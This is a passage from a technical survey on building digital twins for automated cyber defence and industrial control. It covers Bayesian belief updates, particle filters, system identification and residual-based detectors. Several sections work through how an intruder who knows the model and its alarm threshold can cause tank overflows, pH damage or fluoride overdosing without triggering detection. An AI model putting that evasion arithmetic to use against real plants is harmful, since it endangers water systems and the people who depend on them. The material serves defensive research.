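The Glivenko-Cantelli theorem guarantees that the empirical distribution approaches the true one as the number of independent samples grows, but here the samples come from the twin, so the estimate approaches the twin's distribution. If half of the 21,000 samples come from normal operation and a certain range of alert counts appears in 2 percent of them, the usual margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points. The twin's own rate therefore almost certainly lies between 1.7 and 2.3 percent. If the rate on the live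 network is 6 percent, running the twin for another year will make the estimate of the twin's rate more precise but will not correct the difference between the two rates.

Rare observations cause a different problem. If a combination of counts never occurred during normal operation but occurred once during an attack, the table gives it a probability of zero in state 0. If the deployed agent then sees that combination, Bayes' rule raises its belief in an intrusion to exactly 1. But an event that is absent from 10,500 normal intervals may have a probability of up to about 3 in 10,500, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 2,880 intervals in a day, it could happen almost daily on a network with no intruder. Designers can avoid the zeros by smoothing the table, which moves a little probability to combinations that the data lack. They must judge how much to move, and the amount determines how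 strongly the agent reacts to those combinations.

The guarantee also requires independent samples, but neighbouring intervals often resemble each other. A password-guessing attack may run across several intervals, as may a harmless backup job that sets off the detection system. The belief update also assumes that, once the state is known, each interval's observation is independent of the one before. If one harmless job raises the count in ten intervals, the agent treats it as ten separate pieces of evidence.

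### Fitting a curve to the counts

A table works badly when the counts can take many values. In a version of flow control where the attacker adapts to the defender, the observation is a sum of alerts weighted by priority, which ranges from 0 to 22,000. Hammar collected data for 23,000 time steps, or about eight days, which is roughly one measurement per possible value. A table of these measurements would be mostly gaps and chance spikes.

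Hammar instead fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves:

$$\hat z(o \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

Each curve, or component, has a mean $\mu_k$, a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to 1. Hammar used one component for normal operation and three for intrusions. Several components suit intrusions because a network scan may set off thousands of alerts while a login with a stolen password sets off hardly any. Together, the two fitted mixtures have ten free parameters and replace a table with 22,001 entries for each state.

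If the experimenters knew which component had produced each measurement, they could compute the mean and standard deviation of each group directly. The labels distinguish intrusions from normal operation but do not identify the component. Expectation-maximisation, an algorithm published in 1977, solves this by alternating between guessing the groups and recomputing the curves:

1. Choose the number of components and starting values for their means, standard deviations and weights.
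2. For each measurement $o_i$, calculate the probability that each component produced it, given the current values: $$r_{ik} = \frac{w_k\, \mathcal{N}(o_i;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)}{\sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{N}(o_i;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2)}$$
3. Recompute each component from all the measurements, counting measurement $i$ with weight $r_{ik}$. The new mean is $\mu_k = \sum_i r_{ik}\, o_i \,/ \sum_i r_{ik}$, the new variance is the average squared distance from that mean with the same weights, and the new $w_k$ is the average of $r_{ik}$ over all measurements.
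4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values barely change.

In an invented example, two components have equal weight. The first has mean 1,000 and standard deviation 1,000, and the second has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 2,000. A measurement of 3,000 lies two standard deviations from the first mean and one from the second. Step 2 assigns 31 percent of it to the first component and 69 percent to the second. In step 3, the measurement moves both means towards 3,000, with more weight in the second. Normal operation has a single component, so the method gives the ordinary mean and standard deviation.

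Each round of the algorithm leaves the data at least as probable under the model as before. However, the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so analysts usually run it from several starting points. The number of components has to be chosen separately.

The fitted curve fills the gaps in the table, but its shape is an assumption. Five standard deviations above the mean, a Gaussian is about 270,000 times lower than at its peak. Alert counts on a real network can jump this far for harmless reasons, such as a faulty script. The single curve for normal operation gives such a jump almost no probability, while a broad intrusion component still gives it a moderate one. One harmless burst could then make the agent almost certain that an intruder is present.

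### Updating the belief

Once $z$ is available, the agent can apply the belief update of a partially observed decision process. If $b$ is its belief in an intrusion, the prediction step only has to allow for the chance that one has just begun:

$$\hat b = b + (1 - b)\,p$$

Bayes' rule then reweights this prediction by the new observation. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that in the twin, an alert count in a certain high range has probability 0.10 during an intrusion and 0.02 in normal operation. The agent starts with a belief of 0.10, which is not unusual with $p = 0.01$ because the belief would rise from zero to 0.10 in eleven steps if the observations were uninformative.

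An interval with a high count arrives. The prediction step raises the belief to 0.109, and the observation raises it to

$$\frac{0.109 \times 0.10}{0.109 \times 0.10 + 0.891 \times 0.02} \approx 0.38$$

A second high count raises the belief to 0.76. Hammar compares learned strategies with a fixed rule that blocks network flows when the belief exceeds 0.75, so a defender following this rule would now block them.

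Now suppose the live network is noisier than the twin, so that a high count has probability 0.06 in normal operation. The same two intervals should raise the belief to only 0.17 and then 0.26, and it should take six high counts in a row to pass 0.75. The agent's arithmetic, the attack data and the value of $p$ are all correct, but the agent raises a false alarm after two high counts because the twin had too little background noise.

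The error grows fast because each observation multiplies the odds of an intrusion (the belief divided by one minus the belief) by $z(o \mid 1)/z(o \mid 0)$. For a high count, this ratio is 5 in the twin and about 1.7 on the live network, so two high counts multiply the odds by 25 instead of about 2.8, and the gap widens with each further high count.

There would also be more chances for false alarms. If intervals are independent, two high counts in a row happen about once a day at a rate of 2 percent and about ten times a day at 6 percent. They happen even more often if harmless activity tends to fill several intervals. In the extreme case where every burst lasts exactly two intervals, whatever its cause, the second high count adds no information, so the belief should stay at about 0.39 even if the twin's rates are right.

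The noise can arise even with a well-built twin, because alert counts also depend on the number of clients, and the model has no variable for that. Its observation function averages over the load that the emulated clients produced during recording. On a busier day, the agent would treat the extra alerts as evidence of an intruder.

### Keeping several models in play

An agent can also treat the model as uncertain. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, object that most game-theoretic security methods assume a fixed system and a correct model of it. They cite the 2017 NotPetya attack, which was designed to destroy data. Researchers first took it for ransomware, malware that locks up data until the victim pays, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

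In their method, the defender assigns a probability $\rho(\theta)$ to each candidate model $\theta$ and revises it after every observation:

$$\rho_t(\theta) \propto P(o_t \mid \theta, b_{t-1})\, \rho_{t-1}(\theta)$$

In the invented example, the candidates could be a quiet network, where high counts occur in 2 percent of normal intervals, and a noisy one, where they occur in 6 percent. Suppose the defender sees six high counts in 100 intervals and knows that no intruder was present. This result is about 14 times as probable on the noisy network as on the quiet one. If the defender began with equal probabilities, it would assign the noisy network a probability of 94 percent after less than an hour of observation.

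In practice, the defender doesn't know whether an intruder was present, and an intruder also raises the count. Six high counts in 100 intervals are about five times as probable with an intruder present throughout as on a quiet network without one. A defender that considered only these two explanations would conclude that it had an intruder. The same counts are nearly three times as probable on the noisy network as with the intruder, but the defender can take this into account only if someone has included the noisy network as a candidate.

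Hammar and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the defender's probabilities concentrate on the candidate models that best fit the observations if the system stops changing. These models may still be wrong if the true model is not among the candidates, a case their method explicitly allows.

### A century of measurements

Flow control has only two states that matter before the run ends. The industrial replica at KTH, with its three supervisory hosts and two water tanks, has thousands. In Le and Stadler's model, each host is in one of five stages, depending on how far the attacker has got: undiscovered, discovered, scanned, exploited, or inspected for ways to control the process. Each tank is either working normally or corrupted. The state also records the attacker's last action, for which the model allows 15 combinations of target host and tank. The defender has seven possible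 actions. The number of combinations of state and defender action is therefore

$$5^3 \times 2^2 \times 15 \times 7 = 52{,}500$$

A full observation function needs a separate distribution of packet counts for each combination. Le and Stadler assume that each distribution takes about 2,000 measurements, or roughly $10^8$ in total. At 30 seconds per measurement, collecting them would take about 100 years. They recorded for 14 days and collected 40,000 measurements, fewer than one per combination.

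Some of the 52,500 combinations can't occur. For example, the attacker must go through a host to tamper with a tank, and this rule alone reduces the number to 38,500. Even those would take more than 70 years. The figure of 2,000 may be too low, because each observation consists of six packet counts. Sorting each count into just ten ranges would give a million possible observations.

Running many copies of the replica in parallel would shorten the wait, but a hundred copies would still need a year. Le and Stadler instead simplified the model. They assumed that the packet counts in a period depend only on what the attacker does in that period:

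$$z(o \mid s, d) \;\approx\; \hat z(o \mid a)$$

Here $d$ is the defender's action and $a$ is the attacker's. There are at most 15 attacker actions, so collecting 2,000 measurements for each requires at most 30,000 in total. Two weeks of recording can supply that many if the actions occur about equally often.

The assumption makes sense for scans and break-ins, which cause much of their traffic while they are happening. But it leaves out the traffic that the defender causes. Resetting a controller, for example, forces the operators' displays to reconnect to it. In the simplified model, a reset doesn't change the packet counts. An agent trained on this model cannot learn what traffic its own resets cause, so it may respond to the traffic from one reset by resetting again.

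The model also leaves out traffic that depends on the condition of the system. Malware on a compromised host might contact its owner every few minutes, and a corrupted tank might prompt operators to send more commands. In the model, a network with two compromised hosts and an idle attacker produces the same traffic as a clean one. If the agent missed the earlier steps of the attack, it can't detect the compromise until the attacker acts again.

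To track these steps, the agent needs a belief over all 7,500 states. An exact update considers every possible move from one state to another, about 56 million combinations per step. Le and Stadler use a particle filter, which represents the belief with 500 guesses at the current state. The program moves each guess forward according to the model, gives more weight to those that fit the new packet counts, and draws a new set of 500 in proportion to the weights. If 200 of the new guesses have the engineering workstation in the exploited stage, the agent's belief in that stage is 40 percent.

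The agent receives these percentages separately for each host, each tank and the attacker's last action. This keeps the input small but omits correlations between these variables. For example, a 50 percent belief that each of two hosts is compromised could mean that the attacker holds exactly one of them, or that the attacker holds either both or neither. These situations may require different responses, but the agent's input is the same in both.

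### What the modellers assumed

Both studies estimate their observation functions from measurements, but the modellers specify much of the rest, including most of the transition function. In the KTH model, hand-written rules determine how a host moves from one stage to the next. A scan always succeeds, a break-in succeeds with a set probability, and a reset always removes the attacker. Le and Stadler acknowledge that real actions take different lengths of time and have delayed effects, but in their model both sides act at once and effects are immediate. They also limit the model to the system configuration and attack types they studied.

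For one CSLE task, in which the defender adds copies of a service to replace failed ones, Hammar estimates the transition function from the twin's measurements. For a related task, in which the defender decides when to restore compromised copies, the chance that a healthy copy becomes compromised in one step is instead set at 20 percent, plus 20 percentage points for each compromised neighbour. How much a wrong transition probability matters depends on the strategy.

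The attacker's behaviour is also an assumption, and it affects even the parts of the model that come from data. Hammar's thesis uses three scripted attackers for flow control. Each works through a fixed list of scans, break-ins and logins, one action per step, and starts again if it reaches the end before the defender stops it. The observation function for intrusions is an average over these scripts. If scans make up a third of the scripted steps, they also make up about a third of the intrusion data, whatever their share in real attacks.

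A patient intruder would produce a different mix of counts. In the invented example, lower counts have probability 0.90 during an intrusion and 0.98 in normal operation, so each quiet interval is weak evidence that there is no intruder. Suppose an intruder causes one high count, which raises the belief in an intrusion to 0.38, and then does nothing for ten intervals, or five minutes. The belief falls to about 0.26. An intruder who waits an hour between steps could keep the belief low throughout the intrusion.

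If the attacker adapts, the belief update itself requires an assumption about the attacker's strategy. Hammar and colleagues replace the prediction step with one that averages over the actions the attacker might have taken:

$$b_t(s) \propto z(o_t \mid s) \sum_{s'} \sum_{a} \pi_A(a \mid b_{t-1}, s')\, b_{t-1}(s')\, f(s \mid s', d_{t-1}, a)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the attacker's strategy, which may depend on the defender's belief. Logs from scripted attackers can't show how a real attacker would adapt, so the researchers assume that the attacker's goal is the exact opposite of the defender's and that the attacker sees everything the defender sees. This assumption is cautious, but the defender's belief is correct only if the real attacker behaves as assumed. Two defenders with the same logs but different assumptions about the attacker will reach different beliefs.

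For networks with many hosts, Hammar also assumes that the alerts on different hosts are independent once the state of each host is known:

$$z(o \mid s) = \prod_{i} z_i(o_i \mid s_i)$$

Without this assumption, the amount of data needed grows as quickly as in the industrial study. Ten hosts that can each be safe or compromised have 1,024 joint states, each with its own distribution over ten alert counts. Assuming independence reduces this to 20 distributions of a single count, one for each state of each host.

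Real alerts often share a cause. A new detection rule may misfire on every host at once, and a security team's nightly scan reaches all of them within minutes. If a harmless high count has probability 0.02 on each host, the model assigns a probability of about $10^{-17}$ to harmless high counts on ten hosts together, although the scan produces them every night. Because the model treats each host's count as separate evidence of a compromise there, the agent could restart all ten hosts together and take down the service it protects.

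## Modelling the physical process and its controllers

In Le and Stadler's security model, a water tank is either working normally or corrupted. Those two states may be enough to decide when to reset a controller, but they aren't enough to predict how soon an open valve will make the tank overflow. An industrial twin needs a model of the physical process to make that prediction, and another of the controllers that run the process. Engineers usually model the two separately and connect them, because water levels and temperatures change smoothly while a controller switches between a few modes according to its program.

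### A water tank in two equations

The usual starting point for the process is a linear state-space model:

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k) + w(k), \qquad y(k) = C\,x(k) + v(k)$$

For a single tank, the terms have the following meanings:

- $x(k)$ is the true water level at step $k$.
- $u(k)$ holds the inputs, here the flow into the tank and the flow out of it.
- $A$ is the share of the present level that carries over to the next step. It equals 1, because water stays in the tank unless something removes it.
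- $B$ converts flows into changes of level. With steps of one second, its two entries are $1/\text{area}$ and $-1/\text{area}$, where the area is that of the tank's base.
- $w(k)$ is process noise, which changes the real level but is missing from the model, such as an unsteady pump.
- $y(k)$ is the sensor reading, and $C$ equals 1 because the sensor measures the level directly.
- $v(k)$ is measurement noise, such as ripples under the sensor, which changes the reading but not the amount of water.

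With several tanks, $x$ becomes a list of levels and $A$, $B$ and $C$ become matrices. An entry of $A$ can describe how the level in one tank affects the level in another through a connecting pipe.

The first equation is a special case of the transition function $f$ from the decision problem, and the second is a special case of the observation function $z$. If the noise is Gaussian, Bayes' rule reduces to a short calculation called the Kalman filter. At every step, the filter predicts the next reading and subtracts the prediction from the real reading to get the residual. It then corrects its estimate of the state by a fraction of the residual, which keeps the twin's state close to the plant's. For example, if the filter predicts 508 mm, the sensor reads 511 mm and the fraction is 0.2, the new estimate is 508.6 mm.

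### Estimating one tank's inflow and leakage

Suppose an engineer knows neither how fast a valve fills a tank nor how fast the tank leaks. An invented log covers five minutes:

| Minute | Valve opening $u$ | Level at start (mm) | Level at end (mm) | Change $d$ (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 499 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 499 | 502 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 502 | 511 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 511 | 518 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 518 | 515 | −3 |

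The model is $d = q\,u - \ell$ plus noise, where $q$ is the rise per minute from a fully open valve and $\ell$ is the fall per minute from the leak. Least squares picks the values that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The average valve opening is 0.5 and the average change is 3 mm, so

$$\hat q = \frac{\sum (u - 0.5)(d - 3)}{\sum (u - 0.5)^2} = \frac{10}{1} = 10, \qquad \hat\ell = 10 \times 0.5 - 3 = 2$$

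The open valve raises the level by 10 mm a minute and the leak lowers it by 2 mm a minute. If the base of the tank is 1.5 square metres, the inflow is 15 litres a minute and the leak is 3 litres a minute.

Five measurements are too few to estimate the inflow and leak precisely. The standard errors are about 1.2 mm a minute for the inflow and 0.8 mm a minute for the leak, so the true leak could easily be 1 mm or 3 mm a minute. An error of 1 mm a minute hardly matters for a forecast one minute ahead, but it adds up to 60 mm over an hour if nothing corrects the forecast. A model that predicts one step well can therefore be inaccurate over long simulated runs, which is a problem for an agent that trains on them.

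### Finding the states from the data

The state of a tank is easy to name, but a whole plant has pipes, filters and chemical reactions whose condition no sensor measures. Subspace identification works out from the log how many state variables a linear model needs:

1. For each moment in the log, collect the inputs and readings from a window before it and the readings from a window after it.
2. Remove the part of the later readings that the later inputs explain.
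3. Find the combinations of past data that best predict what remains. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, ranks them by importance. The analyst keeps those before a sharp drop, and their number is the number of states.
4. Calculate the value of each combination at each moment, and use these values as the states. Ordinary least squares then gives $A$, $B$ and $C$, as in the tank example, and the remaining errors give the size of the noise.

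*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a room-sized plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that purifies water in six stages. SWaT's public dataset records 24 sensors and 27 actuators, such as valves and pumps, once a second (*No Need to Know Physics*, 2020). The method produced a model with 12 state variables from seven days of SWaT data without attacks, and a model with 25 from 14 days of data from WADI, a water distribution testbed with 127 measured signals.

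Kreso and colleagues then checked whether the residuals from one step helped predict those of the next 20 steps, and found no significant pattern. This is good evidence that the model captures how the plant normally changes from second to second, but the check doesn't cover settings that the plant did not use during those days.

Subspace identification builds a model from a long log in which the inputs vary, without any knowledge of physics. But the model's states are combinations of signals with no physical meaning, so an engineer who replaces a pump can't look up the matching number and change it. The model is also linear everywhere, whereas real equipment saturates. For example, a valve can't open beyond 100 percent, and a full tank can't get any fuller. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) mentions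 a reported attack on a Norwegian dam in which the intruders tried to enter a value of 999 percent, for which a linear model would predict about ten times the effect of 100 percent.

### Fixing the physics and estimating the constants

A grey-box model takes its equations from physics and only its constants from data. For example, water leaves a hole in a tank at a speed proportional to the square root of the depth above the hole. If a leak at the bottom lowers the level by 2 mm a minute when the water is 500 mm deep, the level will fall by 2.8 mm a minute at 1,000 mm. An engineer can predict this without filling the tank that far, whereas a straight line fitted to data from around 500 mm would give the wrong rate.

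A model's constants matter as much as its equations. *Developing a Calibrated Physics-Based Digital Twin for Construction Vehicles* (2025) compared a simulated digging machine with a real one. Calibration reduced the model's error for the largest force on the bucket from 118 percent to about 5 percent.

A fairer test compares the twin with measurements that were not used to calibrate it. *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins for desiccant-based low-dew-point air-conditioning systems* (2026) reports such a test for a real plant that produces extremely dry air. With one fixed set of constants, the twin predicted a heater power of 5.42 kW, 4.8 percent above the measured 5.17 kW. When the operators raised a temperature setting by 2 °C, the supply air warmed by 2.0 °C in the plant and by 2.19 °C in the model. Humidity was not compared in that test, because a controller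 in the plant changed the humidification in response to the new temperature and the physical model did not include that controller.

Errors can be much smaller for a single machine. *Implementation of an Electric Drive Digital Twin* (2026) reports average errors in motor speed of 0.04 and 0.41 percent in two scenarios. The model was briefly less accurate when the load changed quickly, and an average over mostly steady running gives such moments little weight. An attack or a defensive reset is likely to cause that kind of sudden change.

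Grey-box models fail when an equation is missing or wrong, and calibration can hide the fault. If the model leaves out a leak, calibration may compensate by setting the pump's flow too low. The forecasts will then look right until operators switch the pump off. A clogged filter or worn seal can also make the model inaccurate by changing the true values of its constants. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, point out that maintenance and user error also change a machine after engineers have built its model.

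When predictions don't match measurements, a physical model helps narrow down the cause. *An Exemplar of a Digital Twin in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) describes a model of a fluid loop in which the equations stay fixed and two learned models correct the constants. A decision tree uses the mismatch to identify which constants are wrong, and the second model estimates their new values.

### Learned neural models

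A neural network can learn the process from recorded inputs and outputs without equations or an assumption of linearity, but it needs far more data. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) trained a network to imitate a simulated system with only two state variables, using 422,000 steps with a random input at each. A plant logged once a minute would need 293 days to record that many steps, and its operators would be unlikely to allow random commands.

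Neural networks tend to be least reliable at the edges of their training data. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a neural twin of a heated test facility, with a 600-fold gain in speed. In one example, the twin predicted a heating power of 5,332 W when the true value was 5,000 W, an error of 6.6 percent, and its prediction of electric power was 42 percent too low. The electrical predictions were particularly poor near the facility's operating limits.

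*Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) makes the most thorough comparison with working plants. It models two Danish wastewater plants using a hybrid of a state-space model and a neural network. The twin contains several sets of matrices like $A$ and $B$, and a network mixes and adjusts them according to the plant's current condition, such as a storm inflow. The twin takes the planned valve and air settings and predicts what follows.

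The record from the Agtrup plant covers two years, with readings every two minutes. The models were trained on 70 percent of it and tested on stretches of the rest. Accuracy was measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The twin scored 0.75 for ammonium and 0.70 for phosphate. An LSTM, a common type of network for sequences, scored 0.07 and 0.10, and a newer sequence model scored below zero on both. The twin had nearly six times as many adjustable parameters as either of the other models, so its structure may not explain the whole difference.

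The twin was accurate on average but unsafe for choosing actions. Simethy and colleagues tested it on a standard simulator of a wastewater plant, where they could calculate the true outcome of any setting. Pumping less air into the tanks saves energy but can release nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. Of 17 low-air settings that exceeded the limit for this gas, the twin predicted that 15 were safe. An agent that used the twin to find energy-saving settings would tend to choose the ones it wrongly predicted to be safe.

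Their remedy is to simulate each plan four times, once in a single run and three times in segments, split at the one, two or three points where the settings or outside conditions change most sharply. If the single run looks safe but any segmented run exceeds the limit, the program rejects the plan. In a larger set of tests, this check caught 93 of 187 unsafe plans that the twin had approved and wrongly blocked 16 of 653 safe ones. When the forecasts extended over 24 steps instead of 16, it caught none of 194 unsafe plans.

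Rare operating modes are hard to model with any method that relies on logs. *A Cyber-Twin Based Honeypot for Gathering Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes a water treatment plant in which one pump starts only when the main pump fails. Logs from a week of normal operation contain no data on how this backup pump behaves. A grey-box model can use the manufacturer's figures for the pump, but a neural network trained only on those logs has to extrapolate from other conditions.

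### Running the controller's program

A controller's program usually has a memory. For example, it might open a tank's inlet valve when the level falls to 500 mm and close it when the level reaches 800 mm. At 650 mm, the valve may be open or closed, depending on which limit the water reached last. The twin's state must therefore include the controller's memory as well as the level. In the tank from the least-squares example, the water rises by 8 mm a minute for 37.5 minutes and then falls by 2 mm a minute for two and a half hours. A linear model of the level alone cannot produce this cycle.

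The simplest way to reproduce a controller is to run its program in an emulator, as the KTH replica does with OpenPLC. This captures the logic exactly if the emulator supports every instruction. But the emulated controller also has to be in the same state as the real one, and polling the real controller for its state would add load to the network and the device.

Eckhart and Ekelhart (2018), in *A Specification-based State Replication Approach for Digital Twins*, found a way to replicate a system's state in its digital twin by only passively observing the system. They treat a program as a finite-state machine with a set of states $X$, a starting state, and a rule $\delta(x, u)$ that gives the next state from the current state $x$ and input $u$. If two copies of the program start in the same state and receive the same inputs at the same intervals, they go through the same states.

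Eckhart and Ekelhart replay only inputs that come from outside the twin, such as button presses and sensor values, because replaying everything on the real network would deliver some commands twice. For example, when an operator presses a button, the display sends a command to the controller. If the twin contains copies of both devices, replaying the button press makes its own display send that command, and replaying the recorded command as well would duplicate it. Eckhart and Ekelhart's program identifies the outside inputs from the plant's engineering documents, which list the devices and the messages between them.

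They tried this on a small candy production line, where a Siemens controller pushes selected candies off a conveyor belt. In two runs, the twin started about 11 seconds behind the real line. Intervals between changes of a program variable typically differed from those on the real controller by about a tenth of a second, and by at most 1.8 seconds. The real controller logged its variables only every tenth of a second, which may explain much of the typical difference.

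Eckhart and Ekelhart replaced part of the program with a timer because the manufacturer's instructions for the motor would not run in the twin. They set the timer to 1.961 seconds, the average of five runs on the real machine. The twin therefore would not reproduce the delay caused by a jammed motor.

The comparison detected both attempted attacks. In the second, an insider changed the controller's program from a memory card, which left no trace in the network traffic. The real line then ejected a mint candy while the twin, which still had the original program, ejected a cherry one. The method has limits, though. It misses an attack that works equally well on the twin, because the two still agree. A mistake in the documents ends up in the twin, and engineers often can't reset a live controller so that it and the twin start in the same state.

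### Learning the logic from event logs

When engineers don't have the controller's program, they may still have a log of events, such as "level low, valve opens, level high, valve closes", and can learn an automaton from it. An automaton is a diagram of states in which each arrow is an event that leads from one state to the next.

One common approach, state merging, starts with a separate state for each position in the log. If the log contains the tank's four events twice, these states form a chain. The algorithm then merges states that can be followed by the same events. The states after the first and second "valve opens" both lead to "level high", so they become one. Merging turns the chain into a loop of four states. The algorithm can also record how long the system stays in each state, so the automaton includes the filling time of about 37 minutes.

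The modeller must judge how readily the algorithm should merge. An algorithm that merges too little treats harmless new sequences as errors, while one that merges too much accepts sequences the controller would never produce. Adjusting this setting does not help with the backup pump, because its events are missing from the log.

Events alone also don't show the rule behind them, such as the exact level at which the valve closes. *SRLR* (2025) looks for such rules in recordings from SWaT and other systems using symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas that fit the data. An engineer can read these formulas and compare them with the intended program.

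### Residuals as an alarm

Defenders use a process model mainly to compare its predictions with the plant's readings. If an intruder forges a reading or sends a false command to a pump, the residual, which is the difference between the reading $y(k)$ and the prediction $\hat y(k)$, should grow. The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), studied what an intruder who knows the model and the alarm threshold could do. As in their experiment, the example tank's inlet closes at 800 mm and the tank overflows at 1,100 mm. Suppose the level starts at 500 mm, and the detector predicts each reading from the previous one and allows an error of 4 mm a minute. The real level rises by 8 mm a minute, but the intruder makes the sensor report a rise of only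 4 mm, without setting off the alarm. After 75 minutes, the reported level reaches 800 mm and the controller closes the inlet, but the real level has already reached 1,100 mm and the tank overflows.

Forged readings can mislead a twin that uses a Kalman filter, because the filter corrects the twin towards them. A twin that ignored the readings would not be misled, but small errors in its constants would soon make it useless.

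A cumulative test gives the intruder less room. It keeps a running sum of the residuals and subtracts a fixed allowance $\delta$ at each step:

$$S(k+1) = \max\big(0,\; S(k) + |y(k) - \hat y(k)| - \delta\big)$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a limit. With an allowance of 1.5 mm a minute and a limit of 10 mm, the intruder can falsify the level by 10 mm once and a further 1.5 mm a minute without raising an alarm. The inlet then closes when the real level is about 880 mm, well short of an overflow. The timed automaton would also help expose the attack, since the reported filling takes 48 minutes instead of about 37.

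Urbina and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on a six-stage water treatment plant, using 20 undetected attacks on a tank. With the simple threshold, the intruder could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative test could prevent a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes. Urbina and colleagues considered this rate tolerable, though it amounts to more than eight false alarms a day for one tank. They also estimated it from only eight hours of normal operation, long enough for about three such alarms.

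Model quality matters most when the process is highly nonlinear. In another stage of the plant, a controller adds acid when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. A simple linear model with a cumulative test detected every attack in the first trials. But an attacker who knew how the detector worked could lower the pH below 5, acidic enough to damage the filters, in less than three minutes, even when the detector used a more detailed linear model. The best nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes but did not prevent it.

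Kreso and colleagues use their subspace model of SWaT in a different test. Their state-space detector takes the last 60 residuals of every sensor and compares their averages and how they vary together with normal operation. An intruder who keeps each sensor within its usual range may still disturb the relations between sensors. The detector flagged 77 percent of the moments under attack, and 91 percent of the moments it flagged belonged to attacks. For TranAD, a much larger neural network, the figures were 77 and 89 percent. Accuracy was nearly the same, but on an ordinary processor their detector needed 0.12 milliseconds per step and TranAD needed 75. In one long attack on a water level, their detector raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds and TranAD after 88.

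The detector did worse on WADI, finding only about half of the attacked moments. WADI has 127 signals, and 60 readings are too few to estimate how they all vary together, so the score there depends partly on a small constant that Kreso and colleagues add to make the calculation possible. They also warn that large changes of operating mode can cause false alarms, because a linear model is accurate only near its usual operating point.

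High scores on SWaT are weak evidence that a detector would catch an intruder who adapts to the model. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the attackers in the dataset usually made no attempt to hide the effects of their attacks. In one attack, they fixed the reading of a tank's level at 700 mm and kept the outflow pump running for 20 minutes. A model of the tank predicts a falling level, so the residual between the predicted and reported levels reveals the attack.

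### When the intruder has a model too

System identification is just as useful to an intruder who can read the plant's traffic. Mattos and colleagues study this case with a model of fluoride dosing that earlier researchers estimated from a Malaysian drinking-water plant. In the model, the fluoride concentration doesn't respond to a change in dose for 27 minutes. It then moves gradually to its new level, and each extra unit of dosing eventually raises it by 0.93 units.

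In their scenario, the intruder sits between the controller and the plant and increases the fluoride dose in the controller's commands. The intruder then uses a model to estimate the effect of the extra fluoride and subtracts it from the sensor reading. If the model is exact, the controller and the detector receive the same readings as they would without the attack. If the model underestimates the effect by 10 percent, an attack that raises the concentration by 0.5 mg per litre still raises the reading by 0.05 mg per litre. Whether the detector detects that increase depends on whether it exceeds the sensor's normal noise.

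Mattos and colleagues found that a detector that learns the usual pattern of readings over time caught gradual attacks of this kind better than the cumulative test. Neither kind of detector can find an attack that leaves the readings unchanged. To catch one, the operators would need a measurement the intruder can't alter, such as a water sample taken by hand.

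## Why watching a system is not enough to model it

Logs from normal operation record how a system behaves under the loads and settings it has had so far. Hammar and Stadler (2025) call this range the current operating region in *Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning*, and distinguish it from the complete operating region, which includes every combination of load and settings the system is designed for. The current region is usually much smaller, because operators tend to keep settings that work. An agent may take actions that nobody has taken on the system, and a model built from the logs can only extrapolate to their effects.

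The system's existing controller also obscures cause and effect. If a controller opens a valve whenever the water level falls, the log will show an open valve when the level is low, and someone using a simple statistical analysis could conclude that opening the valve lowers the water. Security logs have the same problem. If a firewall blocks more addresses when alerts rise, blocking and alerts rise together in the log, even if blocking reduces the number of attacks.

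Most operating data come from systems under this kind of feedback. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) gives production plants, heating systems and water treatment as examples, and notes that turning off the controller to collect better data would be expensive.

### Four processes with the same log

Let $y(t)$ be the height of the water above its target in millimetres at minute $t$, and $u(t)$ the valve's opening above its usual position in percentage points. A simple model is

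$$y(t+1) = A\,y(t) + B\,u(t) + e(t)$$

where $e(t)$ is a random disturbance. $A$ is the share of a deviation that remains after a minute if the valve stays at its usual position, and $B$ is the effect of the valve. Suppose the controller always sets $u(t) = -0.4\,y(t)$, so it closes the valve by 0.4 points for each millimetre of excess water. Then

$$y(t+1) = (A - 0.4B)\,y(t) + e(t)$$

The log therefore depends on $A$ and $B$ only through $A - 0.4B$. In all four processes below, this number is 0.8:

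| $A$ | $B$ | A deviation without the controller | Effect of opening the valve by 10 points for a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | stays the same | +5 mm |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | shrinks by 10 percent a minute | +2.5 mm |
| 0.8 | 0 | shrinks by 20 percent a minute | none |
| 1.2 | 1 | grows by 20 percent a minute | +10 mm |

With the same starting level and disturbances, the four processes produce identical logs. In one of them the valve has no effect, and in another the level would diverge without the controller. An agent that replaced the controller would need to know which process it was controlling.

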